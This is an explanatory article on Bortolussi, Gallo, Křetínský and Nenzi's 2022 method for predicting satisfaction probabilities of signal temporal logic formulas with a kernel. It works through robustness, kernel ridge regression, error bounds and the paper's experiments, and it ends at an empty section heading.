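# Learning model checking with a kernel for signal temporal logic (Bortolussi, Gallo, Křetínský and Nenzi, 2022)

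## The problem: predicting one property of a system from others

Learning model checking is a method for predicting how likely a random system is to satisfy a property, using only its known probabilities of satisfying other properties. It belongs to formal verification, the part of computer science that checks systems against precisely stated requirements. Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic*. Let M be a system whose runs are random, and call a property written in a logical language a formula. They asked whether someone who knows the probability that M satisfies each of the formulas ψ₁, …, ψₖ can predict the probability that M satisfies a new formula φ, without knowing how M works and without running it.

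The known formulas were selected at random before anyone had φ in mind. φ need not imply any of them or follow from any of them, so logical deduction gives little help. Bortolussi et al. concede that no method can answer the question with complete reliability. They claim high accuracy with little computation for one formal language, signal temporal logic (STL), which describes quantities that change over time.

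In the paper's example, a manufacturer guarantees certain probabilities for a standard list of formulas. A buyer who cares about a property that is not on the list uses the published figures to estimate its probability before buying. In practice, the manufacturer's figures would have to be true, and the list would have to be long and varied. The paper's main experiments used 1000 randomly generated formulas, whereas a manufacturer would choose its own.

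Luca Bortolussi, Giuseppe Maria Gallo and Laura Nenzi worked at the University of Trieste, and Jan Křetínský at the Technical University of Munich. They published the paper in the proceedings of TACAS 2022, a verification conference held in Munich that April. Bortolussi, Gallo and Nenzi had already posted a shorter version of the idea in 2020, *A kernel function for Signal Temporal Logic formulae*. It defined a similarity measure on STL formulas and used it to predict values for new formulas without further simulation, training on 400 formulas about a single variable. The 2022 paper frames the method as a new kind of model checking. It adds bounds on the average prediction error and a normalized version of the scores that STL assigns to trajectories, which limits extreme values. Its experiments are also broader, with up to five variables and some requirements from a public benchmark competition.

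### Three ways to check a random system

Probabilistic model checking, the oldest of the three approaches, needs a mathematical model of the system: its possible states and the probabilities of moving between them. An algorithm then works out how likely the model is to satisfy a formula. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the approach back to the 1980s and surveys its uses, from network protocols to biology, where a typical query is how likely it is that more than 10% of a population is infected within two weeks. The models can become very large, and one analysis of the Bluetooth protocol cited there involved models with more than ten billion states.

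Statistical model checking replaces the analysis of the model with random runs. The checker generates k runs, counts how many satisfy the formula and reports the fraction with a margin of error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, give a classical rule for the number of runs. To come within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take

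k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

At 95% confidence, this rule requires 738 runs for an error of at most 0.05 and 18,445 for an error of at most 0.01. Budde and colleagues consider the rule sound but inefficient, and recommend the sharper Clopper–Pearson interval. Neither calculation depends on the number of states, which helps explain why sampling can beat exhaustive analysis on large models. The runs usually come from an executable model, but they can also come from an unknown system if someone can run it.

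Learning model checking takes as input a list of pairs (ψᵢ, pᵢ), each a formula with its value on the system, and needs neither a model nor runs. The value may be a probability, a yes or no, or some other score. A learning algorithm processes the list once and produces a function from formulas to predicted values. For each further formula, probabilistic model checking has to analyse the model again, and statistical model checking has to evaluate the formula on the stored runs. Learning model checking only evaluates the learned function, whose size depends on the number of training formulas and not on the system.

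This method gives a weaker guarantee than sound statistical model checking, which limits the chance of a wrong answer about the specific formula the user asked about. The bound that Bortolussi and colleagues prove limits the average error over formulas from some random source, so the error on the user's own formula could still be large. They say they are "not intending to replace standard model checking in standard situations" but are aiming at cases where information about the system and computing resources are both extremely scarce. A system with a component from another company might be such a case. *stl2vec* (Saveri, Nenzi and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with three of the same authors, uses the same name for the task.

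### Signal temporal logic and robustness

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL. Its formulas describe trajectories, which are single runs of a system recorded as real values that change over time. The simplest formulas are comparisons such as x ≥ 1, or more generally f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≥ 0 for a continuous function f. Larger formulas combine smaller ones using negation (¬, "not"), conjunction (∧, "and") and the until operator U[a,b], where [a,b] is a time window. "Eventually φ", written F[a,b] φ, abbreviates true U[a,b] φ, and "always φ", written G[a,b] φ, abbreviates ¬F[a,b] ¬φ.

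Operators can be nested. Saveri and colleagues give the example of a room whose temperature will reach 25 degrees within 10 minutes and then stay above 22 degrees for the next hour. In STL, this is F with a 10-minute window, applied to the conjunction of "temperature ≥ 25" and G with a 60-minute window on "temperature ≥ 22".

A trajectory either satisfies a formula or does not, but STL also has a finer scale. The robustness of a formula φ on a trajectory at time t, written ρ(φ, t), is a number that says how strongly the trajectory satisfies φ (positive) or violates it (negative). It follows the structure of the formula:

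| Formula | When it holds at time t | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x is at least c | x(t) − c |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | both hold | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| F[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time from t + a to t + b | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times t′ |
| G[a,b] φ | φ holds at all times from t + a to t + b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times t′ |
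| φ U[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some time t′ from t + a to t + b, and φ holds from t to t′ | the maximum, over those t′, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) from t to t′ |

These rules are still in standard use. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) restates the rules for comparisons and logical connectives in the same form.

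Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, state two theorems that justify the definition. The first, soundness, is that a trajectory satisfies the formula φ if its robustness ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. The second is that if a trajectory satisfies φ with robustness r > 0, every other trajectory that stays within a distance less than r of it at all times also satisfies φ. When ρ is exactly zero, the trajectory is on the boundary, and an arbitrarily small change can make it satisfy or violate φ.

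In a small example of these rules, a system produces one of three trajectories, each with probability 1/3. Their values at times 0, 1 and 2 are (0.5, 1, 2), (0, −1, −1) and (1.5, 0.5, −0.5), with straight lines in between. We evaluate every formula at time 0, with a window from 0 to 2. A straight segment has its highest and lowest points at its ends, so for F and G of a single comparison we need only the three listed values.

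The formula F(x ≥ 1) means "x reaches 1 at some point". Its robustness is the largest value of x, minus 1, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 on the first trajectory, 0 − 1 = −1 on the second and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 on the third. The formula G(x ≥ 0) means "x never drops below 0", and its robustness is the smallest value of x. The until formula (x ≥ 0) U (x ≥ 1) requires x to stay at or above 0 until it reaches 1. On the first trajectory, x starts 0.5 above 0 and ends 1 above the threshold of 1, so the robustness is the smaller margin, 0.5.

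| Trajectory | F(x ≥ 1) | G(x ≥ 0) | (x ≥ 0) U (x ≥ 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 2) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satisfaction probability | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Expected robustness | 1/6 | −1/3 | 0 |

The last two rows hold the quantities that learning model checking is meant to predict. A system with random runs is a stochastic process, or a probability distribution over trajectories. The satisfaction probability of a formula is the probability that a random trajectory satisfies it, which here is the share of positive entries in the column. The expected robustness is the average of the entries. For F(x ≥ 1) that is (1 − 1 + 0.5)/3 = 1/6, and for G(x ≥ 0) it is (0.5 − 1 − 0.5)/3 = −1/3. Neither quantity determines the other. For example, the first and last formulas have the same satisfaction probability but different expected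 robustness.

The example also shows why deduction cannot answer the paper's question. Suppose someone knows only that the first two formulas have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and wants the probability that both hold on the same trajectory. The laws of probability imply only that it lies between 0 and 1/3. The true value is 1/3, because the first trajectory satisfies both formulas. A sharper estimate requires some idea of how similar the formulas are, meaning whether they tend to hold on the same trajectories.

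### Regression from similarities

Regression uses cases with known numbers to predict the numbers for new cases. Standard regression works on vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. Its simplest form, the linear predictor, multiplies each entry of a vector x by a weight and adds up the results. This sum is the inner product ⟨w, x⟩ of x with the weight vector w.

A linear predictor often fails on raw inputs. Bortolussi and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive-or, the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it is true at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1). (The paper's text swaps these labels, but the inequality it derives is right.) The true points lie on one diagonal of a square and the false points on the other, so no straight line separates them. Adding the product of the two inputs as a third coordinate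 makes them linearly separable. The function Φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) is a feature map, which turns an input into a vector of features that suit the task. Applying the weights (1, 1, −2) to these features gives x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which equals 1 at the two true points and 0 at the two false ones.

Somebody had to think of that product. For complicated inputs nobody knows in advance which features matter, so it is tempting to include a great many, and then the computation becomes slow. The kernel trick avoids that cost. It relies on a result called the representer theorem, which applies when the regression penalizes large weights. The best weight vector is then a combination of the feature vectors of the training examples,

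w = α₁Φ(x₁) + … + α_NΦ(x_N),

where x₁, …, x_N now stand for whole training inputs. Any part of w at right angles to all those vectors would leave the predictions on the training data unchanged and only make w longer. The prediction for a new input x becomes

f(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + α_Nk(x_N, x), with k(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩.

The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. The calculation uses the feature vectors only through k, so anyone who can compute k directly never has to write the features down, even if there are infinitely many of them.

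For exclusive-or the kernel is k(x, z) = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + x₁x₂z₁z₂, where the subscripts number the two coordinates. Written with this kernel, the predictor from above is 3k((0, 1), x) + 3k((1, 0), x) − 2k((1, 1), x). At x = (1, 1) the three kernel values are 1, 1 and 3, so the prediction is 3 + 3 − 6 = 0, which is correct. The trick saves no work with only three features, but it does when the features far outnumber the training examples.

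Kernel ridge regression is the method that Bortolussi and colleagues use in their main experiments to find the coefficients α. It minimizes the sum of squared errors on the training examples plus a penalty λ‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and λ > 0 sets how much simplicity counts against a close fit. If K is the N × N matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples, y the vector of their known values and I the identity matrix, the solution is

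α = (K + λI)⁻¹y.

The problem has exactly one solution and one unknown per training example, however many features the kernel covers. In the smallest case, there is one training formula, with value 2/3 and similarity 1 to itself. If λ = 0.1, its coefficient is (2/3)/1.1, or about 0.61. The prediction for a new formula with similarity 0.5 to it is then about 0.30. A formula with similarity 0 gets the prediction 0, whatever its true value, so predictions for formulas unlike any in the training set are unreliable.

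In learning model checking, the inputs are formulas and y holds their known values on the system. The method requires a kernel for formulas. The STL kernel of Bortolussi and colleagues compares two formulas by their robustness on the same random trajectories. Comparing their text would not give a good kernel, because G(x ≥ 0) and ¬F¬(x ≥ 0) look different but mean the same, and F(x ≥ 1) and G(x ≥ 1) differ by one letter but can have very different probabilities.

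## How the kernel is built and what is proved about it

Formulas vary in length, so it is hard to turn their text into vectors of equal length. Bortolussi and colleagues instead treat a formula as a function. For a fixed formula φ, the robustness ρ(φ, ξ) at time 0 assigns a number to every trajectory ξ. This function serves as the feature vector of φ, with one entry for each of the infinitely many possible trajectories.

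### From robustness to similarity

For functions, the inner product is an integral instead of a sum:

k′(φ, ψ) = ∫ ρ(φ, ξ) ρ(ψ, ξ) dμ₀(ξ).

The base measure μ₀ is a fixed probability distribution over trajectories, so k′ is the average product of the two formulas' robustness values over trajectories drawn from μ₀. Trajectories that satisfy both formulas or violate both raise the average, and those that satisfy only one lower it. The paper's general definition also integrates over the time t at which the formulas start. Fixing t = 0 gives the "untimed" kernel, which is much faster to compute.

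Suppose that μ₀ gives probability 1/3 to each of the three trajectories from the earlier example. On these trajectories, F(x ≥ 1) has robustness 1, −1 and 0.5, and G(x ≥ 0) has robustness 0.5, −1 and −0.5. Then k′ = (0.5 + 1 − 0.25)/3, or about 0.42.

The size of k′ depends on arbitrary choices of scale. The comparison 10x ≥ 10 means the same as x ≥ 1 but has ten times the robustness, so x ≥ 1 would be more similar to it than to itself. The next step therefore divides by the lengths of the two feature vectors:

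k₀(φ, ψ) = k′(φ, ψ) / √(k′(φ, φ) k′(ψ, ψ)).

This is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 between a formula and itself, and −1 between a formula and its negation. In the example, k′(φ, φ) is 0.75 for F(x ≥ 1) and 0.5 for G(x ≥ 0), which gives k₀ = 0.68.

The last step is a Gaussian function:

k(φ, ψ) = exp(−(1 − k₀(φ, ψ))/σ²).

The similarity is now 1 when the features of two formulas point in the same direction, and it falls towards 0 as the directions diverge. The parameter σ² determines how fast it falls, and so how close two formulas must be for one to affect the prediction for the other. With σ² = 0.2, the similarity of F(x ≥ 1) and G(x ≥ 0) is exp(−0.32/0.2), or about 0.20.

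The paper prints this exponent as −(1 − 2k₀)/σ², probably by mistake. The printed function is still a kernel, because it equals the Gaussian exp(−(2 − 2k₀)/σ²) times the constant exp(1/σ²). In kernel ridge regression, a constant factor only rescales the penalty λ. However, this one makes a formula's similarity to itself exp(1/σ²), about 148 for σ² = 0.2, whereas the paper's error bound assumes 1. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (Candussio, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) prints the exponent as −(2 − 2k₀)/(2σ²), which simplifies to the form above, and gives 0.2 as the default for σ². Bortolussi also co-wrote that paper.

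### Why it is a kernel

To keep the integral in k′ finite, the proof assumes that no trajectory ever exceeds some fixed number B in absolute value. The function f in a comparison f(x) ≥ 0 is continuous, so its values on these trajectories are bounded too. Let M(φ) be the largest absolute value that any comparison in φ can reach. Negation, minimum and maximum never produce a number larger in absolute value than their inputs, so |ρ(φ, ξ)| ≤ M(φ) on every trajectory, and the average of ρ² is at most M(φ)². This places ρ in L², the space of functions with a finite average square, where the integral of a product is always finite and is an inner product.

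A kernel must also be positive semi-definite. This means that for any formulas φ₁, …, φₙ and any real numbers v₁, …, vₙ, the sum of vᵢvⱼk′(φᵢ, φⱼ) over all pairs i, j is never negative. Moving the sum inside the integral proves it:

Σᵢⱼ vᵢvⱼ k′(φᵢ, φⱼ) = ∫ (Σᵢ vᵢ ρ(φᵢ, ξ))² dμ₀(ξ) ≥ 0.

In kernel ridge regression, this property ensures that the matrix K + λI has an inverse for every λ > 0.

To show that k₀ and the Gaussian are kernels, the paper relies on general results in the textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* (Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, 2012; the paper cites a later edition). Dividing by the lengths only scales each feature vector to length 1, so k₀ is still an inner product. Sums, products and limits of kernels are also kernels, and the power series of exp(k₀/σ²) in k₀ has only positive coefficients, so exp(k₀/σ²) is a kernel. The Gaussian is this function divided by the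 positive constant exp(1/σ²), so it is a kernel too.

### How the base measure draws a trajectory

An inner product of finite vectors can give every entry the same weight. There is no uniform probability distribution over all continuous trajectories, so the weights are a design choice. Bortolussi and colleagues define μ₀ by a sampling algorithm. With the settings in their paper, it draws a trajectory from time 0 to time 100 as follows:

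1. Draw the starting value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw another number from the same distribution and square it. The result, K, is the total variation of the trajectory, or the distance it travels up and down in all.
3. Place 99 random points between 0 and K. The gaps between neighbouring points are the sizes of the 100 steps.
4. Choose up or down as the first direction with equal probability, and reverse direction at each later step with probability 0.1.
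5. Join the resulting values by straight lines.

Most of these trajectories are simple. K has an average of 1 and exceeds 4 in fewer than 5% of draws, and the direction changes only about ten times in 100 steps. In the 2020 version, Bortolussi and colleagues explain that they favor simple trajectories because formulas that differ on them should be further apart than formulas that differ only on complex ones. As a result, Saveri and colleagues point out, formulas that differ only on a few complicated trajectories count as practically equivalent.

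The chosen settings make this effect strong. A trajectory travels a distance of 1 on average over 100 time units, so it travels about 0.1 in 10 units, the longest window in the paper's random formulas. The starting values vary far more than that. On a typical trajectory from μ₀, "x is at least 0 at some time in the next 10 units" and "x is at least 0 throughout the next 10 units" therefore have almost the same robustness. Their k₀, calculated from the settings, is at least 0.98. On a system that oscillates quickly, the first formula could hold almost always and the second almost never. The 2020 version used the same distribution for K but only 20 time units, so its trajectories moved five times as fast. Saveri and colleagues note that users can replace μ₀ with another distribution, such as the one that generated their data.

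Since K has no upper limit, μ₀ violates the boundedness assumption in the proof. Bortolussi and colleagues answer that it is enough for large trajectories to be exponentially rare. This is true for linear comparisons such as x ≥ c, the only kind in their random formulas. It can be false for functions that grow quickly. For example, the average of ρ² under μ₀ is infinite for F[0,10](eˣ ≥ 5).

### Normalized robustness and sampling

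The paper's normalized robustness removes this difficulty. It replaces the value f(x) of each comparison with tanh(f(x)), which lies between −1 and 1, and leaves the other rules unchanged. The function tanh is increasing, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so applying it before or after a minimum, maximum or negation gives the same result. The normalized robustness of any formula is therefore tanh(ρ). It has the same sign as ρ, so it still shows whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.

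Bortolussi and colleagues introduced tanh to limit the influence of extreme values. Under μ₀, x typically stays between −3 and 3, so x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 are both almost always false, but their ordinary robustness is about −10 and −10,000,000 respectively. The second value would dominate a regression that minimizes squared errors. Dividing by lengths in k₀ does not solve this, because it changes the similarities and not the values to be predicted. After tanh, both values are almost exactly −1.

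No general formula gives the integral in k′, so the authors estimate it from n = 10,000 trajectories sampled from μ₀:

k′(φ, ψ) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ρ(φ, ξᵢ) ρ(ψ, ξᵢ).

Each formula is represented by a list of 10,000 robustness values, one for each trajectory sampled from μ₀ rather than from the system. The estimate of k′ is the inner product of two such lists divided by n, so it is positive semi-definite regardless of sampling error. With normalized robustness, every product lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of the estimate is at most 0.01.

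### A prediction from two formulas

The three trajectories in the example serve both as μ₀ and as the runs of the system. Suppose the training set contains only F(x ≥ 1), with satisfaction probability 2/3, and its negation, with probability 1/3. Their k₀ is −1, so with σ² = 0.2 their similarity is exp(−10), which is practically zero. If the penalty λ is also close to zero, the regression coefficients almost equal the known values, 2/3 and 1/3.

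The new formula G(x ≥ 0) has similarity 0.20 to F(x ≥ 1) and 0.0002 to the negation. The predicted probability is

0.20 × 2/3 + 0.0002 × 1/3 ≈ 0.135,

against a true value of 1/3. The prediction is too low because G(x ≥ 0) is not very similar to either training formula. Raising σ² to 1 makes the similarities larger, but then the prediction is about 0.51, which is too high. A better prediction requires training formulas closer to G(x ≥ 0), so a training set that is to serve for any new formula has to be large and varied.

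### The bound on the average error

The paper's main PAC bound is for classification. Each formula has a true class y(φ), which is 1 or −1, for example according to whether one particular trajectory satisfies it. The sign of the learned function h(φ) is the prediction. For m training formulas, the paper states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + Λ/√m + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

Here L̂(h) is the share of training formulas that h classifies wrongly, and L(h) is the expected share for new formulas from the same random source. Λ is an upper limit on the norm of h, the length of its weight vector, which equals √(αᵀKα). The bound requires no assumptions about how the system works, and it applies at once to all functions with norm at most Λ, so it covers whichever one the learning algorithm selects.

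The term Λ/√m comes from the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the allowed functions can fit random labels of 1 and −1. If they can fit random labels well, a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that a function will predict well on new data. When every feature vector has length 1, adding m of them with random signs gives a vector of length about √m, because most of the sum cancels. Dividing by m and multiplying by Λ, the largest allowed length of the weight vector, gives Λ/√m.

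In their experiments, Bortolussi and colleagues found norms between 10 and 1000, with a median of about 40. For Λ = 40, 95% confidence and 1,000 training formulas, the last two terms of the bound are 1.26 and 0.13. Together they allow an error rate 1.39 above the training error, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The paper states that a margin of 0.05 requires about 650,000 formulas, but the bound gives a margin of 0.055 for that number and requires about 777,000 to reach 0.05. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound requires far more formulas than they needed in practice, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from the experiments.

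These figures depend on whether the measured norm includes the square root, which the paper's main text omits and its appendix includes. If the value of 40 is αᵀKα without the root, the norm is about 6.3, and the margin for 1,000 formulas is 0.33.

Even a tight bound would limit only the average error, so a 5% error rate could still include wrong answers on every formula of some rare type. The bound also does not apply to formulas from a different source than the training set, such as an engineer's own requirements.

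The classification bound is also a problem because halving all the coefficients of h halves its norm but leaves every predicted class the same, so a bound on wrong classes cannot depend on the norm alone. The theorem behind it in *Foundations of Machine Learning* is for functions whose only values are 1 and −1, while h can take any real value. *Error bounds for binary classification based on Rademacher averages*, a tutorial from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, explains the usual remedy, which is to count a training example as correct only if h has the right sign and an absolute value of at least γ, called the margin. The textbook's version for kernels does this and replaces Λ/√m by 2Λ/(γ√m). With γ = 1 and Λ = 40, this term is about 0.10 for 650,000 formulas, and reaching 0.05 takes about 2.6 million.

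*Margin based generalization bounds*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, adds that the user must choose γ before seeing the data or accept a small extra term in the bound. The same applies to Λ, which Bortolussi and colleagues suggest setting from the norm of the trained function.

Predicting probabilities or expected robustness is regression, for which the paper has a separate bound. It limits the mean squared error on new formulas to the training error plus

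4MΛ/√m + 3M√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)),

where M is an upper limit on the difference between h(φ) and the true value for every formula. In the textbook the last term contains M² instead of M. The authors say that limiting the robustness is manageable but that limiting h is much harder. If self-similarity is 1, the size of h(φ) can never exceed Λ, but with Λ = 40 this allows M to be 41, and the corrected margin is above 16 even for 650,000 formulas. For probabilities, cutting off predictions below 0 and above 1 would reduce M to 1. The margin would then be about 0.20, hardly better than always answering 1/2, which has a mean squared error of at most 0.25.

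## How accurate the predictions were in the paper's experiments

In the main experiments, Bortolussi and colleagues used 1000 random formulas for training, another 1000 for testing and 200 for validation.

A generator built each formula from the outside in, starting with an operator. Each position below it became a comparison with probability 0.5 and otherwise another operator, with all operators equally likely. A comparison had the form x ≥ θ or x ≤ θ, where x was one of the system's variables and the threshold θ came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Time windows started at 0 and ended at a random whole number from 1 to 10. The formulas had about six operators and comparisons on average.

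Bortolussi et al. repeated each experiment on expected robustness and satisfaction probability 500 times, using averages over 5000 trajectories as the true values. They repeated the experiments on single trajectories 1000 times. One run took about 10 seconds on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory, including the time to sample trajectories for the kernel.

The "true" values are estimates, averaged over 5000 trajectories. For a formula with probability 1/2, such an average has a standard error of 0.007. Training and test values came from the same trajectories, so the reported errors measure how well the method predicts averages over that sample. Errors against the exact probabilities would probably be somewhat larger.

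### Three tasks under the base measure

In the first group of experiments, the system was μ₀, the distribution that defines the kernel. The table shows the errors for trajectories with three variables. The relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the true value. Only 5% of the test formulas have errors above the 95th percentile.

| Predicted quantity | Median relative error | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Median absolute error |
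|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness on one trajectory | 0.045 | 0.870 | 4.28 | 0.039 |
| Normalized robustness on one trajectory | 0.019 | 0.564 | 2.86 | 0.012 |
| Expected robustness | 0.044 | 0.548 | 2.41 | 0.029 |
| Expected normalized robustness | 0.007 | 0.133 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| Satisfaction probability | 0.008 | 0.586 | 81.8 | 0.003 |

Bortolussi et al. predicted whether a single trajectory satisfies a formula by predicting the robustness and taking its sign. Accuracy was always above 96%. With normalized robustness, the median accuracy was 99.5% for one variable, 98.9% for two and 98.5% for three, and it was slightly lower each time with ordinary robustness. The formulas with wrong predictions mostly had a true robustness close to zero, where a tiny error can change the sign.

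Three numbers in the paper's main text differ from those in its appendix. For satisfaction probability, the text gives a mean absolute error of 0.0759 and the appendix 0.0076. Only the second can be right, because a mean absolute error never exceeds the square root of the mean squared error, which here is √0.000247, or about 0.016. For expected robustness, the text gives a mean squared error of 0.0015 and the appendix 0.0150. The appendix is right here too, because a mean absolute error of 0.0637 requires a mean squared error of at least 0.0041. For normalized robustness on one trajectory, the paper's main table gives a median relative error of 0.006 and the appendix 0.019. Several entries in that row of the main table seem to be one column too far to the right, so the table above uses the appendix's number.

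### Probabilities near zero

The predicted satisfaction probabilities have a very small median relative error, but a very large one at the 99th percentile. Bortolussi and colleagues plotted the errors from one experiment and found that all the large ones were for formulas with a probability close to zero. The smallest positive probability that 5000 trajectories can produce is 0.0002, and at that value an absolute error of only 0.016 gives a relative error of about 80.

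Bortolussi et al. conclude that the median is the proper measure of a typical error. This is reasonable for a random formula, but it is little help to someone who has to check that a failure is rare. If a failure has probability 0.001, the median absolute error of 0.003 is three times that probability. Someone who gets a prediction of 0.003 cannot tell whether the failure rate is one in a thousand or one in a million. The prediction can even be negative, because kernel ridge regression does not keep it between 0 and 1.

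Stating the requirement in terms of the system working rather than failing makes the relative error smaller but doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a system works with probability 0.999 and the method predicts 0.996. The relative error is 0.3%, better than the median in the paper. But the implied probability of failure is 0.004 instead of 0.001, a relative error of 300%.

Statistical model checking does much better here if the user can run the system. After 5000 runs without a failure, the user can state with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.0006.

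The extreme relative errors for satisfaction probability were larger with fewer variables, although Bortolussi and colleagues call three variables the toughest case. The 95th percentile was 1.51 for one variable and 0.876 for two, and the 99th percentile was 176 for one variable and 130 for two.

### What makes the predictions better or worse

More training formulas helped, with diminishing returns. For the expected robustness of formulas about one variable, the errors were:

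| Training formulas | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.739 | 0.202 |
| 200 | 0.311 | 0.087 |
| 400 | 0.247 | 0.069 |
| 1000 | 0.196 | 0.050 |

These mean relative errors are far above the medians reported earlier because a few formulas with true values near zero dominate the mean.

Additional variables made the task harder. With 1000 training formulas, the mean relative error rose from 0.187 for one variable to 0.488 for five, and the mean absolute error roughly doubled, from 0.054 to 0.112. The median accuracy of true-or-false predictions was still above 97% with five variables, the most the authors tried.

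Longer formulas had less effect on accuracy. Changing the generator so that the average formula had about 100 operators and comparisons instead of 6 raised the median relative error from 0.028 to 0.045. With only 100 training formulas, the error rose from 0.054 to 0.096.

Bounding the time windows made no significant difference to accuracy, though this may hold only for μ₀, whose trajectories change slowly. Integrating over all starting times, as in the general definition of the kernel, reduced the errors by less than 10% and made training five times slower. The Gaussian step improved accuracy threefold over the normalized kernel k₀.

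The results in the paper's appendix only partly support its claim that kernel ridge regression was as good as other regression methods or better. The appendix compares four methods, each with 400 training formulas and several values of σ. For expected robustness, support vector regression, which uses only some of the training formulas to make predictions, had the lowest mean squared error, 0.29. Kernel ridge regression reached 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.31 of a simple method that predicts from the most similar training formulas. For satisfaction probability, kernel ridge regression was clearly the best, with an error of 0.00047 compared with 0.0018 for support vector regression.

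The accuracy of the predictions depended on σ. Kernel ridge regression had an error of 0.00047 with σ = 1 but 0.16 with σ = 0.05, which is more than 300 times as large. The authors usually chose σ by cross-validation, which means testing several values on formulas with known answers.

The comparison of methods may also come from an older set-up. An error of 0.29 is more than 20 times the error for one variable in the main experiments, but it equals the best result in the 2020 version. In that version, Bortolussi and colleagues used a different formula generator, with thresholds between −7 and 7. They preferred support vector regression for systems other than μ₀ because it was among the most accurate methods and needs fewer kernel evaluations per prediction.

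### Three engineering requirements

Random formulas may differ from those that engineers write, so the 2022 paper also includes three formulas from a public competition, which Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) describe in *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report*. Competitors had to find inputs that make a simulated system violate a requirement. Two of the formulas concern a car's automatic transmission, and the third an engine's fuel control.

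| Name | Formula | Meaning | Median absolute error | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | G[0,20] (v < 120) | The speed v stays below 120 | 0.0229 | 0.0316 |
| AT51 | G[0,30] ((¬g₁ ∧ ◦g₁) → ◦G[0,2.5] g₁) | After a shift into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 time units | 0.0081 | 0.0086 |
| AFC27 | G[11,50] ((rise ∨ fall) → G[1,5] (\|e\| < 0.008)) | From 1 to 5 time units after a sudden throttle change, the control error e is small | 0.0146 | 0.0160 |

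The symbol ∨ means "or" and → means "implies". The proposition g₁ holds when the car is in first gear, and ◦φ abbreviates F[0.001,0.1] φ, which means that φ holds a moment later. In a rise, the throttle goes from below 8.8 to above 40 within 0.05 time units, and a fall is the reverse.

The method always predicted correctly whether a trajectory satisfied these formulas. All three have windows longer than any in the random training formulas of the main experiments, and most of the windows in AFC27 do not start at 0. This is some evidence that the method works on formulas other than those its own generator produces.

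The perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because someone who always answered "true" would also be right almost every time on ordinary runs of such systems. Ernst and colleagues explain that the organizers set the limits so that violations would be fairly hard to find. Bortolussi and colleagues do not state which trajectories they used or how many violated each formula. The errors in predicted robustness are more informative, and they are about as small as for random formulas.

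### Systems other than the base measure

A buyer's system will behave differently from μ₀. To test whether the kernel still works on a different system, Bortolussi and colleagues simulated biochemical models from the software library StochPy. They kept the kernel from μ₀ but took the training and test values from each model's runs. The table shows the results for expected normalized robustness, and its last column shows the accuracy for single trajectories.

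| System | Variables | Median relative error | 95th percentile | Median absolute error | Accuracy on single trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 1 | 1.6% | 0.360 | 0.008 | 98.4% |
| Isomerization | 2 | 2.6% | 0.569 | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| Transcription | 3 | 7% | 1.49 | 0.049 | 94.5% |

The paper calls these results "remarkably promising", and the typical errors are small, though larger than under μ₀. For Transcription, the median relative error is about ten times that for μ₀ with the same number of variables. One formula in twenty had a relative error above 1.49. A prediction that far off either has the wrong sign or is more than twice as large as the true value.

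The kernel from μ₀ predicted expected robustness more accurately than a kernel computed from the system's own trajectories. The authors compared the two on Immigration, Isomerization and a fourth model, Polymerase. They had found the same in 2020. They think this is because μ₀ covers a wide range of behaviour, so even two very similar formulas will differ clearly on some of its trajectories. The trajectories of a particular model cover a narrower range and reveal fewer differences. Isomerization, whose trajectories are the most alike, gave the worst results.

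An extreme case shows how the narrower range can make predictions worse. Suppose that a system always produces the same trajectory, on which one formula has robustness 0.1 and another 0.9. With a kernel from this system, each formula's feature vector has a single entry. Dividing each vector by its length turns both entries into 1, so k₀ is 1 and the regression has to predict the same value for both formulas. With the varied trajectories of μ₀, the two normalized vectors would usually differ.

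In this example, the same prediction would be correct for satisfaction probability, because the trajectory satisfies both formulas. The advantage of μ₀ might therefore be smaller for probabilities, or disappear, but the published comparison covers only expected robustness.

### Whether the method needs access to the system

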